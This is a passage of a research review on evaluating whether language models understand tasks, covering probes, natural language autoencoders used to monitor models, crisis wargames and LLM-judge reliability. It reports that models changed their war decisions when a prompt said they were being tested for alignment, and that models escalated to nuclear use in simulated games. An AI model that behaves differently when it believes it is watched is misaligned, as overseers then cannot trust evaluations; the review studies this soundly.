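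The results were worse for the orbit model, whose force predictions had implied a nonsensical law of gravity. The state here is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After brief training on tasks that depended on this state, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. A comparison model that was given the true state made force predictions that recovered Newton's law, so predicting the forces was possible.

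The operational definition of task understanding requires a model to readily reuse its picture of the state when the task changes, and a low score shows that the model doesn't. The model may still have a picture that brief training failed to draw on. Models with higher scores also did better on new Othello tasks, such as judging whether black or white had more discs.

### Turning a large model's activity into text

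Apart from Gemma 2, the models in these experiments are small and can do only one kind of task. Researchers want a much fuller account of large general models but have found it difficult to produce. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings has shifted from trying to explain them completely toward work that can help with safety within 18 months.

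One reason for the shift is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. As models improve at this, their visible reasoning will become less useful for checking how they understand a task.

Tools that translate activations into text could help to fill this gap. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. If *h* is the original list, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction, they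 try to minimise

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖².

The trained tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain summary of the work, explains that the researchers use this indirect measure because they can't check a description directly, as nobody knows what the activations encode.

Editing a description can test whether it reflects something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

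Descriptions can also contain false claims about the text the model has just read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. In the text adventure, such a tool might correctly report that the player is looking for a light but put the lamp in the wrong room. An evaluator couldn't easily tell whether the model or the tool had made the mistake. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so evaluators can use recurrence as a rough filter.

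Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding large models directly, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. But an evaluator who knew what each neuron responds to wouldn't immediately know which room the model has put the lamp in. They would also have to work out how the neurons jointly represent the state of that particular game.

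### Labels for an open-ended task

Training a probe to read a fact requires the right answer for each training example. This is easy in Othello, because a program can label all 64 squares after every move. Similarly, a computer-run text adventure can provide the lamp's location, and the event log in Werewolf can provide each player's role and past votes. In QUACK, a probe trained on crew members' locations might help separate an impostor's lies from honest mistakes. If the probe placed the impostor in Storage but the impostor claimed to have been in Electrical, the claim would look more like a lie.

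The editing experiments and the inductive bias probe also depend on a known state. Researchers need the rules of Othello to work out which moves an edited board allows, and they need to know which boards are the same before they can test whether a model treats them alike. Text descriptions don't require labels, but without labels it is hard to tell which details are false.

In a simulated crisis, researchers can create labels for any fact the briefing determines. They could write many briefings that give a country either two or three aircraft carriers, train a probe to read the number from the model's activations, and then edit the model's representation of that number to see whether its orders change. This would test whether the model keeps track of the forces, even though nobody could say which orders were best. They couldn't train a similar probe for how a frightened government would respond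 to a blockade, because nobody knows the right label.

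## Comparing models with human players when no outcome can be verified

In crisis wargames, players decide how a government should respond to an imagined crisis. These games are about the hardest case to evaluate, because an evaluator can't use the briefing or an engine to check whether a response was wise. Researchers have therefore often used people as a baseline, giving models and human players the same crisis and comparing their responses. ARC-AGI-3 also compares models with people, but there the game confirms each win.

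### What wargames are for

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame as a structured way to study human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. Wargames don't reveal which decision was right, and professionals don't claim that they do. Nobody has observed a nuclear war between two states, so analysts watch how experienced people reason in an imagined one. The players bring professional knowledge and attitudes to risk that an interview might not reveal, and they explain their choices in a debrief. Analysts might learn which intelligence reports players tend to ignore, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive.

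In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) accept that a game without human players is only a simulated wargame. They also argue that it's unreasonable to expect one "correct" answer from an open-ended game, because real crises depend on many small details that the game leaves out. So even if a model plays exactly as experts do, this shows only that it resembles them and does not show that it understands the crisis.

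### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

The best-known comparison with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The conference version, published in October 2024, compares 107 national security experts in 21 teams with two models. A later version covers 214 experts in 48 teams and adds a third model. All three models are now old.

In the game, Chinese militia boats harass an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. Each team plays senior officials who advise the president. In the first move, they advise on when the fleet may fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled defence system. The president then uses the system regardless of their advice, and it kills Chinese sailors. In the second move, the team plans a response. The two moves offer 21 possible actions, and the designers intended none of them to be best. For the comparison, a single model wrote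 the discussion among all six members of a team and then chose the team's actions, in 80 games per set-up.

The table shows how many of the 21 actions each model chose about as often as the experts did, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Version | Experts | Teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference version | 107 | 21 | 13 | 8 | – |
| Later version | 214 | 48 | 16 | 10 | 9 |

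This way of counting matches is generous because, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points can go undetected for an action that teams choose half the time. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, also matched the experts on the most actions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if resemblance to experts tracked understanding.

Lamparth and colleagues also compared whole sets of actions, using random sets as a baseline. The models' sets overlapped heavily with the experts', but random sets are a weak baseline. If a coin toss decides each action, one team in four will give the fleet contradictory orders, to fire at Chinese vessels and to hold fire at all costs. A player who had never read the briefing but knew which options officials usually prefer would match the experts much more closely than a random set does.

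The researchers got better evidence by telling some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to keep the status quo. This difference affected the choices of the experts and of every model, in both versions of the study. A player working from a fixed list of popular options would not have reacted to it. The result therefore shows that the models used the information, though not that they changed their choices in the same way as the experts.

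### Aggression and "farcical harmony"

The models were also consistently more likely than the experts to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon and, in the second move, to increase weapons production. GPT-3.5 was the most likely of the three to fire at Chinese vessels.

The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation, in that order. In the conference version, Lamparth and colleagues report that adding these priorities to the prompt raised the share of games in which GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels by 17 percentage points. This looks like a failure to avoid escalation, but a player could also defend firing as a way to protect American lives, the president's first priority.

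The researchers compared overall aggression by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions a team chose from the number of aggressive ones. They acknowledge that these labels are subjective. Twelve of the fourteen options in the second move count as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and an option called "Preserve Status Quo/Deter". A team that selects more options may therefore look more aggressive. When the models wrote longer discussions, they chose more actions and their aggression scores rose. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought the scores closer to the experts' but moved the number of actions further from the experts'.

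The simulated discussions were poor. Each official typically spoke once, briefly agreeing with the others, and the chair then announced a consensus. In one GPT-4 example, the deputy secretary of state prefers to hold fire at all costs but, in the same speech, accepts the option everyone else supports. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when they told the models that the players must discuss their options.

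Professional wargamers would consider this a serious failing, because much of a game's value lies in how a team reaches its decision. Matching the experts' actions is also weak evidence that a model can discuss a decision well, since GPT-3.5 matched them most often but wrote worse discussions than the other models. Still, the length of the discussions affected which actions the models chose.

### Pacifists and sociopaths

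In the study's most useful test, which doesn't need the experts, the researchers described all the players on a team as strict pacifists, or all of them as aggressive sociopaths, and left the rest of the game unchanged. They found no significant difference in the actions any of the models chose.

Nobody has to know the right response to the crisis to see that something is wrong here. Let *P*(*a* | *d*) be the probability that a model chooses action *a* when the players fit description *d*. If the model takes the players' characters into account, then

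*P*(*a* | pacifists) ≠ *P*(*a* | sociopaths) for at least some actions *a*.

The test requires agreement only that such different people would not run a military crisis in the same way, so nobody has to say what either probability should be. Vafa and colleagues' distinction recall is also based on the idea that a model should treat two different states differently, but there the rules of the game determine which states differ, while here people have to judge the differences by common sense.

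With 80 games for each description, the test could miss a difference of about 15 percentage points on a single action, but pacifists and sociopaths should differ by far more than that. The models may still have been able to explain what a pacifist is but failed to use the description, which was a small part of a long briefing. That would still be a failure at this task, which was to imitate a particular team.

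Hogan and Brennen found the opposite in their own simulation, where two fictional countries claim the same province. They gave each leader either a "dove" or a "hawk" description and ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. Chance could explain the difference between one and four, but not between one and 14.

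The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the models were given different kinds of description. The hawks' descriptions included a goal to pursue even if it meant starting a war, and the doves' included an instruction to avoid war at all costs. A model can act on such a description just by following instructions, but given only the word "pacifist", it has to work out what a pacifist would do. Hogan and Brennen's system also differed in that players wrote their own plans instead of choosing from a menu, and a model decided what happened next.

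Failing a test like this is more informative than passing it, because a model might pass by becoming more violent whenever it reads the word "sociopath", without understanding how a sociopath would handle this crisis. An evaluator should therefore also change details that ought to make no difference.

### A sentence that changed the decision

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) ran both kinds of test on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a leader and rated its willingness to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. The chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost could each be low or high, which gave 32 scenarios. Each model judged every scenario ten times.

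On average, the models reacted to all five facts in the direction we would expect. They were more willing to fight when success was likely or the public approved, and less willing when the costs were high. They therefore passed the test that the older models failed with the pacifists, although these facts were much harder to overlook in such a short prompt.

Chupilkin then added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start. The crisis stayed the same, but average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 afterward. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success, as they did not clearly give more to civilian deaths.

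The models may reasonably have treated the sentence as an instruction about which values to apply, so the result doesn't show that they misunderstood the crisis. But a comparison with people is hard to interpret when one sentence in the prompt can make the same model look more or less like a human leader.

### Newer models and student players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with students at American universities. The students had played four crisis simulations, three of them with two rounds. In each round, a group representing a country or organisation chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

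Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. The best models did clearly better than that in the first round, but agreement in the second round was about at chance level.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices, whereas the prompt required each model to give its choices for both rounds in a single reply. The models therefore planned the second round without knowing what had happened in the first, which may be a simpler explanation for the difference.

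Even the 54% is hard to judge. The study compares the models with about one student decision per choice, so it can't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If two groups would agree only half the time, the best models were as close to the students as other students would be. Solopova and colleagues also note that agreement measures similarity, not the quality of a strategy.

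### Nuclear crises without human players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

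At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming.

The rules are part of the explanation. After each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Models could see from earlier turns what escalation had gained. Escalation carried a risk because nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a player who made concessions while the other side attacked would lose territory. Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its games without an announced deadline. GPT-5.2 held back in such games and lost all four that it played against other models.

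Whether this escalation shows understanding depends on the reference world. Under the game's code, escalating was often a sound way to win, so a model that escalated may have understood the game well. In a real nuclear crisis, the same choices look terrible because a territorial lead would not be worth the risk to the country's cities. A human official might refuse to fire in the game because it stands for a real crisis. Payne had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under these rules.

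Looking only at how the games ended would also be misleading. Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out nuclear war, but it had not chosen that action in either. The game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and it did so in both of these games.

Panda and Reddie object that treating such experiments as wargames is a category error. A wargame is a method for studying how people think, so games between models provide data about models and very little about human conflict. They also find the escalation unsurprising. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models are trained on this material, but not on the private discussions in which officials express their doubts.

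They criticize the commentary on Payne's study more than the study itself, which they call thoughtful. They are right about what the games can reveal about people, but their criticism matters less for an evaluator who wants data about the models.

Payne argues that simulations become useful once researchers have established where models reason like people and where they don't. Researchers could then run thousands of games that would be impossible with human players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly argues for using experiments with models to supplement human studies, partly because other researchers can rerun them exactly. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares models' actions with what governments did in real crises between 1945 and 2015. The historical record shows what leaders chose, but not whether another choice would have gone better.

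Payne also answers the objection that the scenarios, which resemble the early Cold War, prompted the models to act out Cold War roles. Each model played both sides, and the three behaved very differently in the same scenarios. The setting therefore probably doesn't explain the differences between the models, but it could still have made all three more willing to use nuclear weapons.

The models' predictions of their opponents' moves may be the most useful evidence about understanding in Payne's study. An evaluator can check them against what the opponent did next, even though nobody can say whether a nuclear threat was the right move. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out war is 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These errors would be easier to interpret if compared with those of a simple forecaster that always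 expects the opponent to repeat its last action.

### Is the game fair, and is it fun?

None of the wargame studies can show whether a model that differs from people is better or worse than they are. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where this is sometimes possible. It used 121 two-player games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards or winning conditions. More than 450 people read the rules and, without playing, judged either how a game was likely to end, which shows how fair they thought it was, or how much fun it would be. Language models answered the same questions.

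For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play on a scale from −1 to 1. The table compares judgements of fairness with these estimates. *R*² is the share of the variation between games that the judgements account for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Judge | *R*² with perfect play | Average distance from perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 0.42 |
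| o1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

From GPT-4 to o3, OpenAI's models came closer to both perfect play and people's judgements when judging how the games should end. GPT-5 came closer still to perfect play but moved away from people's judgements. An evaluator who scored models by their resemblance to people would therefore have rated GPT-5 below o3, although GPT-5 was more accurate.

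However, people asked whether a game is fair may well have been thinking of beginners, so their answers weren't necessarily wrong. A game that the first player can always win with perfect play may be quite fair between two beginners who don't know the winning strategy. Collins and colleagues recognise that the answer depends on what counts as reasonable play. They also found it harder to make GPT-5 judge like a novice than to make o3 judge like a perfect player.

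There is no computed answer for how fun a game is, so if GPT-5 disagrees with people, we can't use perfect play to decide who is right. Still, resemblance to people is a better standard for fun than for fairness, because whether a game is fun depends on whether people enjoy it. Models that reasoned in writing generally came closer to people's ratings than those that answered directly, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer. People also disagreed with each other about some games. They were predicting how fun the games would be without having played them, so asking people after they had played would be a better check on both the models and the novices.

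### When resemblance to people is evidence

Language models learn from human writing, so a model can resemble people by imitating what they usually say about a crisis. A good strategist, meanwhile, may notice an option that most people miss. Suppose we think it is as likely as not that a model understands a wargame. A model that understands it would choose the experts' usual action 60% of the time, because it sometimes finds something better, while an imitator would do so 80% of the time. If the model chooses the usual action, the probability that it understands the game is

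(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43.

With these numbers, a model's resemblance to the experts is slight evidence that it doesn't understand the task. The resemblance would be evidence of understanding if most alternatives to the experts' choice were blunders that an imitator would often make. In a crisis simulation, nobody knows which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

Averages can also hide important differences. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often reproduce human behaviour in aggregate and that more capable models become more deterministic. A model could match how often experts choose an action without capturing which experts choose it. The models in the Taiwan game probably did this, since they matched many of the experts' averages but ignored what kind of people were playing. Many studies don't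 even check averages. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 language-model simulations, 15 of which relied only on whether the behaviour seemed plausible.

How much resemblance to human players matters also depends on what the model was asked to do. The Taiwan study prompted its models to behave as humans would, as accurately as possible. For that task, the experts' choices are close to an answer key, and a model would have failed if it gave a brilliant response that no expert would consider. Solopova and colleagues instead asked their models to decide as experienced analysts, so a model that disagreed with the students may have made a better decision.

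Comparing how models and people respond to a change is more informative than comparing their usual choices, even when the task is to imitate people. An evaluator could give human teams and models the same crisis, then change one fact that the usual commentary on such crises doesn't cover, such as which ally has secretly promised to stay neutral. A model that only repeats typical responses would be unlikely to change its choices as the human teams do.

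## Methods that need no reference: agreement between samples and ratings by judges

Recruiting experts to play a wargame is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have no human players to compare a model with. Two cheaper methods need neither human players nor an answer key. An evaluator can give a model the same task several times and measure how much its answers agree, or ask a judge, usually another language model, to rate a single answer. Both are easy to apply to a story or a simulated crisis, where few other checks are available.

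### Semantic entropy

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this variation to detect confabulations, their term for claims that are both false and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model given the same instructions each time named the right form of a protein on some attempts and the wrong form on others.

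Their method has three steps. They sample several answers to a question, usually ten. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, they calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of the samples in group *c*. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two meanings.

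Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models, all now old, using four sets of factual questions and one of arithmetic problems. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

The method can't detect errors that a model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that when all of a small model's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong about a quarter of the time on one set of trivia questions and 44% of the time on another. Semantic entropy is zero in all these cases, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The paper's own replacement did only somewhat better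 than chance, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.67. On questions chosen because people often get them wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 for semantic entropy.

More capable models may make more of these repeated errors, but the evidence for a general trend is weak. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) calls the errors "entrenched" when the model also gives them a high probability. On trivia questions, the best score based on agreement was 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only about 0.65 for the larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions about people, places and other entities, it was 0.67 for Llama-3-8B and 0.77 to 0.79 for the other two.

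### Five good moves and one false claim

On a factual question, disagreement between samples is a warning sign because at most one of the answers is right. But in the game, a player at the top of the cellar stairs could sensibly fetch the lamp, call down, wait, lower the rope or look for a candle. A model that understands the game might choose each of these twice in ten samples. Its semantic entropy would be ln 5, or about 1.61, the same as for a model that answered a factual question with five different dates, twice each. A model that wrote "I light the lamp I took from the kitchen" ten times would have an entropy of 0, even though the player never took the lamp.

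Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured a milder version of this problem. They wrote 539 questions with a single right answer and matched each with a question that had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They then checked how well 16 measures of uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on the first kind of question to 0.429 on the second, averaged over five models. All 16 measures did worse on the second kind, and the models' stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

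Semantic entropy was still much better than chance on the second kind of question. But the question about the Civil War has only two right answers, while a story may have thousands of good continuations. The loss could therefore be much larger in storytelling, and nobody could measure it the way Goloburda and colleagues did, because they relied on lists of accepted answers.

### Agreement about the state

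Farquhar and colleagues had already met a similar problem when they applied their method to biographies written by GPT-4. If they sampled the next sentence several times, one version might describe the person's family and another the person's job, even if the model wasn't uncertain about either. They therefore split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

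An evaluator can do the same with a game by measuring agreement about the state instead of the move. The table shows three invented models at the top of the stairs. Each makes ten moves and is asked each time what the player is carrying.

| Model | Ten moves | Entropy of the moves | Ten answers about what the player is carrying | Entropy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Five good moves, twice each | 1.61 | "A rope" ten times | 0 |
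| B | Fetch the lamp, ten times | 0 | "A rope" six times, "a rope and a lamp" four times | 0.67 |
| C | Light the lamp, ten times | 0 | "A rope and a lamp" ten times | 0 |

Model A's moves vary between samples but its description of the game doesn't, so it no longer scores badly on the second measure. Model B always makes a good move but doesn't reliably describe what the player has. Model C's descriptions are as consistent as model A's but always wrong. Only a check against the game's record can distinguish A from C, so this change removes the false alarms but still misses errors that a model repeats in every sample.

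The record must also determine the answer to each question. If the storyteller hasn't decided who is humming in the cellar, a model that names a different person in each sample hasn't made a mistake. But it would be a mistake to name the miller's daughter and later in the same story describe the hummer as a stranger. An evaluator can test for this kind of contradiction by keeping the first half of the story fixed and sampling only the rest.

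Another approach is to compare all the claims in the samples. *HalluScan* (2026) extracts the claims from each answer and divides the number that two answers share by the number of different claims in the two combined. Suppose one answer mentions the rope, the humming and the lamp in the kitchen, and another mentions the rope and the darkness. They share one claim out of four, so their agreement is only 0.25, even though they don't contradict each other. The formula counts a claim missing from one answer as disagreement, which is a serious flaw when answers can be about different things. Chauhan's proposal for long texts, counting how many other samples contain or imply each claim, has the same weakness.

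Direct questions avoid this because every sample has to address the same point. But they may prompt a model to check something it had not checked when it chose its move, so its answers could be more accurate than the understanding that produced the move.

### Rewording a crisis

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured agreement between samples on a task with no right answers. They used a version of the Taiwan Strait game that Lamparth and colleagues had given to experts, but the models wrote advice to the president instead of choosing from a menu. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

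The researchers compared texts using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning by comparing a language model's internal representations of their words. If *B*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) is the score for two answers, the inconsistency of a set of answers is the average of

1 − *B*(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

over all pairs. To learn what the numbers meant, they first edited ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differed in meaning at least somewhat.

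In the main test, each model answered the same prompt 20 times, with temperature, which controls how random its choices are, at the usual setting of 1. All five models scored well above the level expected from rewording alone. In one pair of GPT-4 answers that scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops. The second advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese boats. Both recommended talks through the United Nations.

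Both answers could come from an accurate reading of the crisis, since experts also disagree about what to do in it. The inconsistency might still alarm an official, because the advice depends on chance. The models became more consistent when the researchers asked for a response to one specific incident, which they think is because fewer responses were reasonable. If so, the score depends partly on how open the question is.

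A separate test gives better evidence about understanding because it changed only the prompt's wording. The researchers wrote two alternatives with the same meaning for each bullet point and combined them at random into 20 versions of the prompt. They set the temperature to 0 to remove nearly all the randomness and left out Claude, whose answers can vary even at that setting. The answers still differed by more than a change of wording would explain. A player who understood the briefing would have no reason to change the advice when a sentence was rephrased.

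However, the effect of rewording was modest, producing about as much inconsistency as a temperature of 0.2 and clearly less than a temperature of 1. According to the paper's abstract, equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than random sampling, but this isn't true of rewording alone at the normal temperature. Prompts that changed the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision had larger effects, but those changes could reasonably lead to different advice.

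A temperature of 0 can also exaggerate small shifts. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 51% to advising that the destroyer be withdrawn and 49% to advising the opposite, and a new wording swaps the two figures. Each probability has changed by only two percentage points, but the model's advice is reversed. A fairer test would sample each wording many times and compare how often each kind of advice appears. An evaluator could also ask about facts in the briefing under each wording, such as how many aircraft carriers the country has, because those answers shouldn't change.

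### Ratings and rubrics

Agreement between samples doesn't measure how good an answer is, so evaluators also rate outputs against a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with a description of what each score means. For the text adventure, the criteria might be that the narration is vivid, fits earlier events and gives the player something to do. An LLM judge scores the output against the rubric. LLM judges are fast and can rate qualities that conventional programs can't compute, such as whether a scene is tense.

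Researchers validate a judge by checking whether its scores match people's scores, stay the same when something irrelevant changes, and fall when someone deliberately adds an error. A judge can pass one check and fail another.

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a favourable result on the first check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 100 pieces of writing, half creative and half reports. Three experts reviewed the judges' scores and reasons, and agreed with both 90.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the experts didn't score the writing themselves. Someone who would have given a story 7 out of 10 may well accept an 8 that comes with a sensible explanation.

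Agreement can be much lower when people have scored the texts independently. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one. When GPT-4o simply received the rubric and gave a score, its kappa was 0.44 on student essays and 0.17 on summaries.

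Their own method raised these figures to 0.71 and 0.42. It turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, requires the judge to support its decisions with evidence from the text, and checks that evidence against the text where possible. It also uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the judge's decisions to the human scale. The plain prompt had no such examples, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but Hong and colleagues report that the conversion doesn't explain the whole improvement.

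Quoted evidence makes a score easier to audit, but it shows only that the words are in the text. A judge could accurately quote "I light the lamp I took from the kitchen" as evidence that the player is resourceful, even if the player never took a lamp from the kitchen. To find that mistake, the judge would have to compare the quotation with the game's record.

The rubric also strongly affects a judge's accuracy. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone. The researchers then split any criterion met by more than two of eight sample answers into narrower ones, and removed criteria that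 favoured a weaker model's answers. With these rubrics and a weighting that reduced double counting, GPT-4o was right 73.3% of the time. The researchers could tell good rubrics from bad because they knew which answers were better, which people rating stories or crisis plans usually don't know.

### Edits that should change a rating and edits that shouldn't

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality unchanged and change it when a small edit changes the quality. Neither requirement is enough alone. A judge that calls every story good meets the first requirement but misses every error. A judge that tosses a coin changes its verdict after half of the planted errors, but it also does so after half of the harmless edits, so those changes don't show that it can detect errors. Vafa and colleagues' two checks on state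 tracking are also needed together.

Researchers have built many edits to test judges, some that should leave the score unchanged and others that should change it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) swaps the order of two answers and gives the judge a standard rubric, a stricter one or one that requires evidence first. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes edits of the first kind by paraphrasing an answer or changing its layout, and of the second kind by reversing its meaning. *BabelJudge* (2026) corrupts numbers, removes names and repeats sentences. Repeating sentences makes an answer longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the longer version is rewarding length.

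The design in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) may be the most useful for games and stories. It edits the source instead of the answer. A model picks one fact the answer depends on and changes it throughout the supporting passages, so that an answer that was right before is now wrong. In the text adventure, an evaluator could show a judge the same lamplit scene with two records, one in which the player took the lamp and one in which the player left it behind. A judge that gives the scene the same mark for consistency both times isn't using the record.

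Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a judge that often failed such tests. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether responses in medical conversations met criteria written by clinicians, such as naming a suitable drug and dose. They then trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. The classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing gets 50%.

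Even a perfect judge could produce that result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Anyone who knows that models rarely give exact doses, for example, could predict many verdicts without reading the responses. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this problem, so they ran a more direct test. For each of 493 criteria, another small model wrote one response that met the criterion and one that violated it, and the judge rated both. The last column shows the results expected if the judge tossed a coin each time.

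| Judge's verdicts on the two responses | Qwen2.5-7B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% | 25% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% | 25% |
| Said that both met the criterion | 21.7% | 25% |
| Said that both violated it | 22.7% | 25% |

These figures imply that the judge assessed about 60% of the single responses correctly, only slightly better than chance. Some of the failures may be due to the model that wrote the responses, although the researchers inspected its output.

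They also reversed the criterion while keeping the response the same. The judge changed its verdict as expected for 16.8% of one model's responses and 32.2% of another's. These low figures are harder to interpret because a good judge would sometimes reject a response under both criteria. For example, a response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". In most cases where this judge kept its verdict, it had rejected the response both times.

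Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, so the study is weak evidence of how often the best current models fail as judges. It does show that a judge can return confident verdicts in the right format even when those verdicts barely depend on what it is judging. An evaluator who uses a newer judge can run the same test before relying on it.

### Two rubrics for the same hints

A judge can also fail because of the information the evaluator gives it. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) studies an assistant that listens to a conversation and draws on a stored profile of the user. It occasionally shows the user a hint of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. A judge rated the same hints with two rubrics meant to measure helpfulness: the original rubric from an earlier project and a reconstruction based on that project's published principles.

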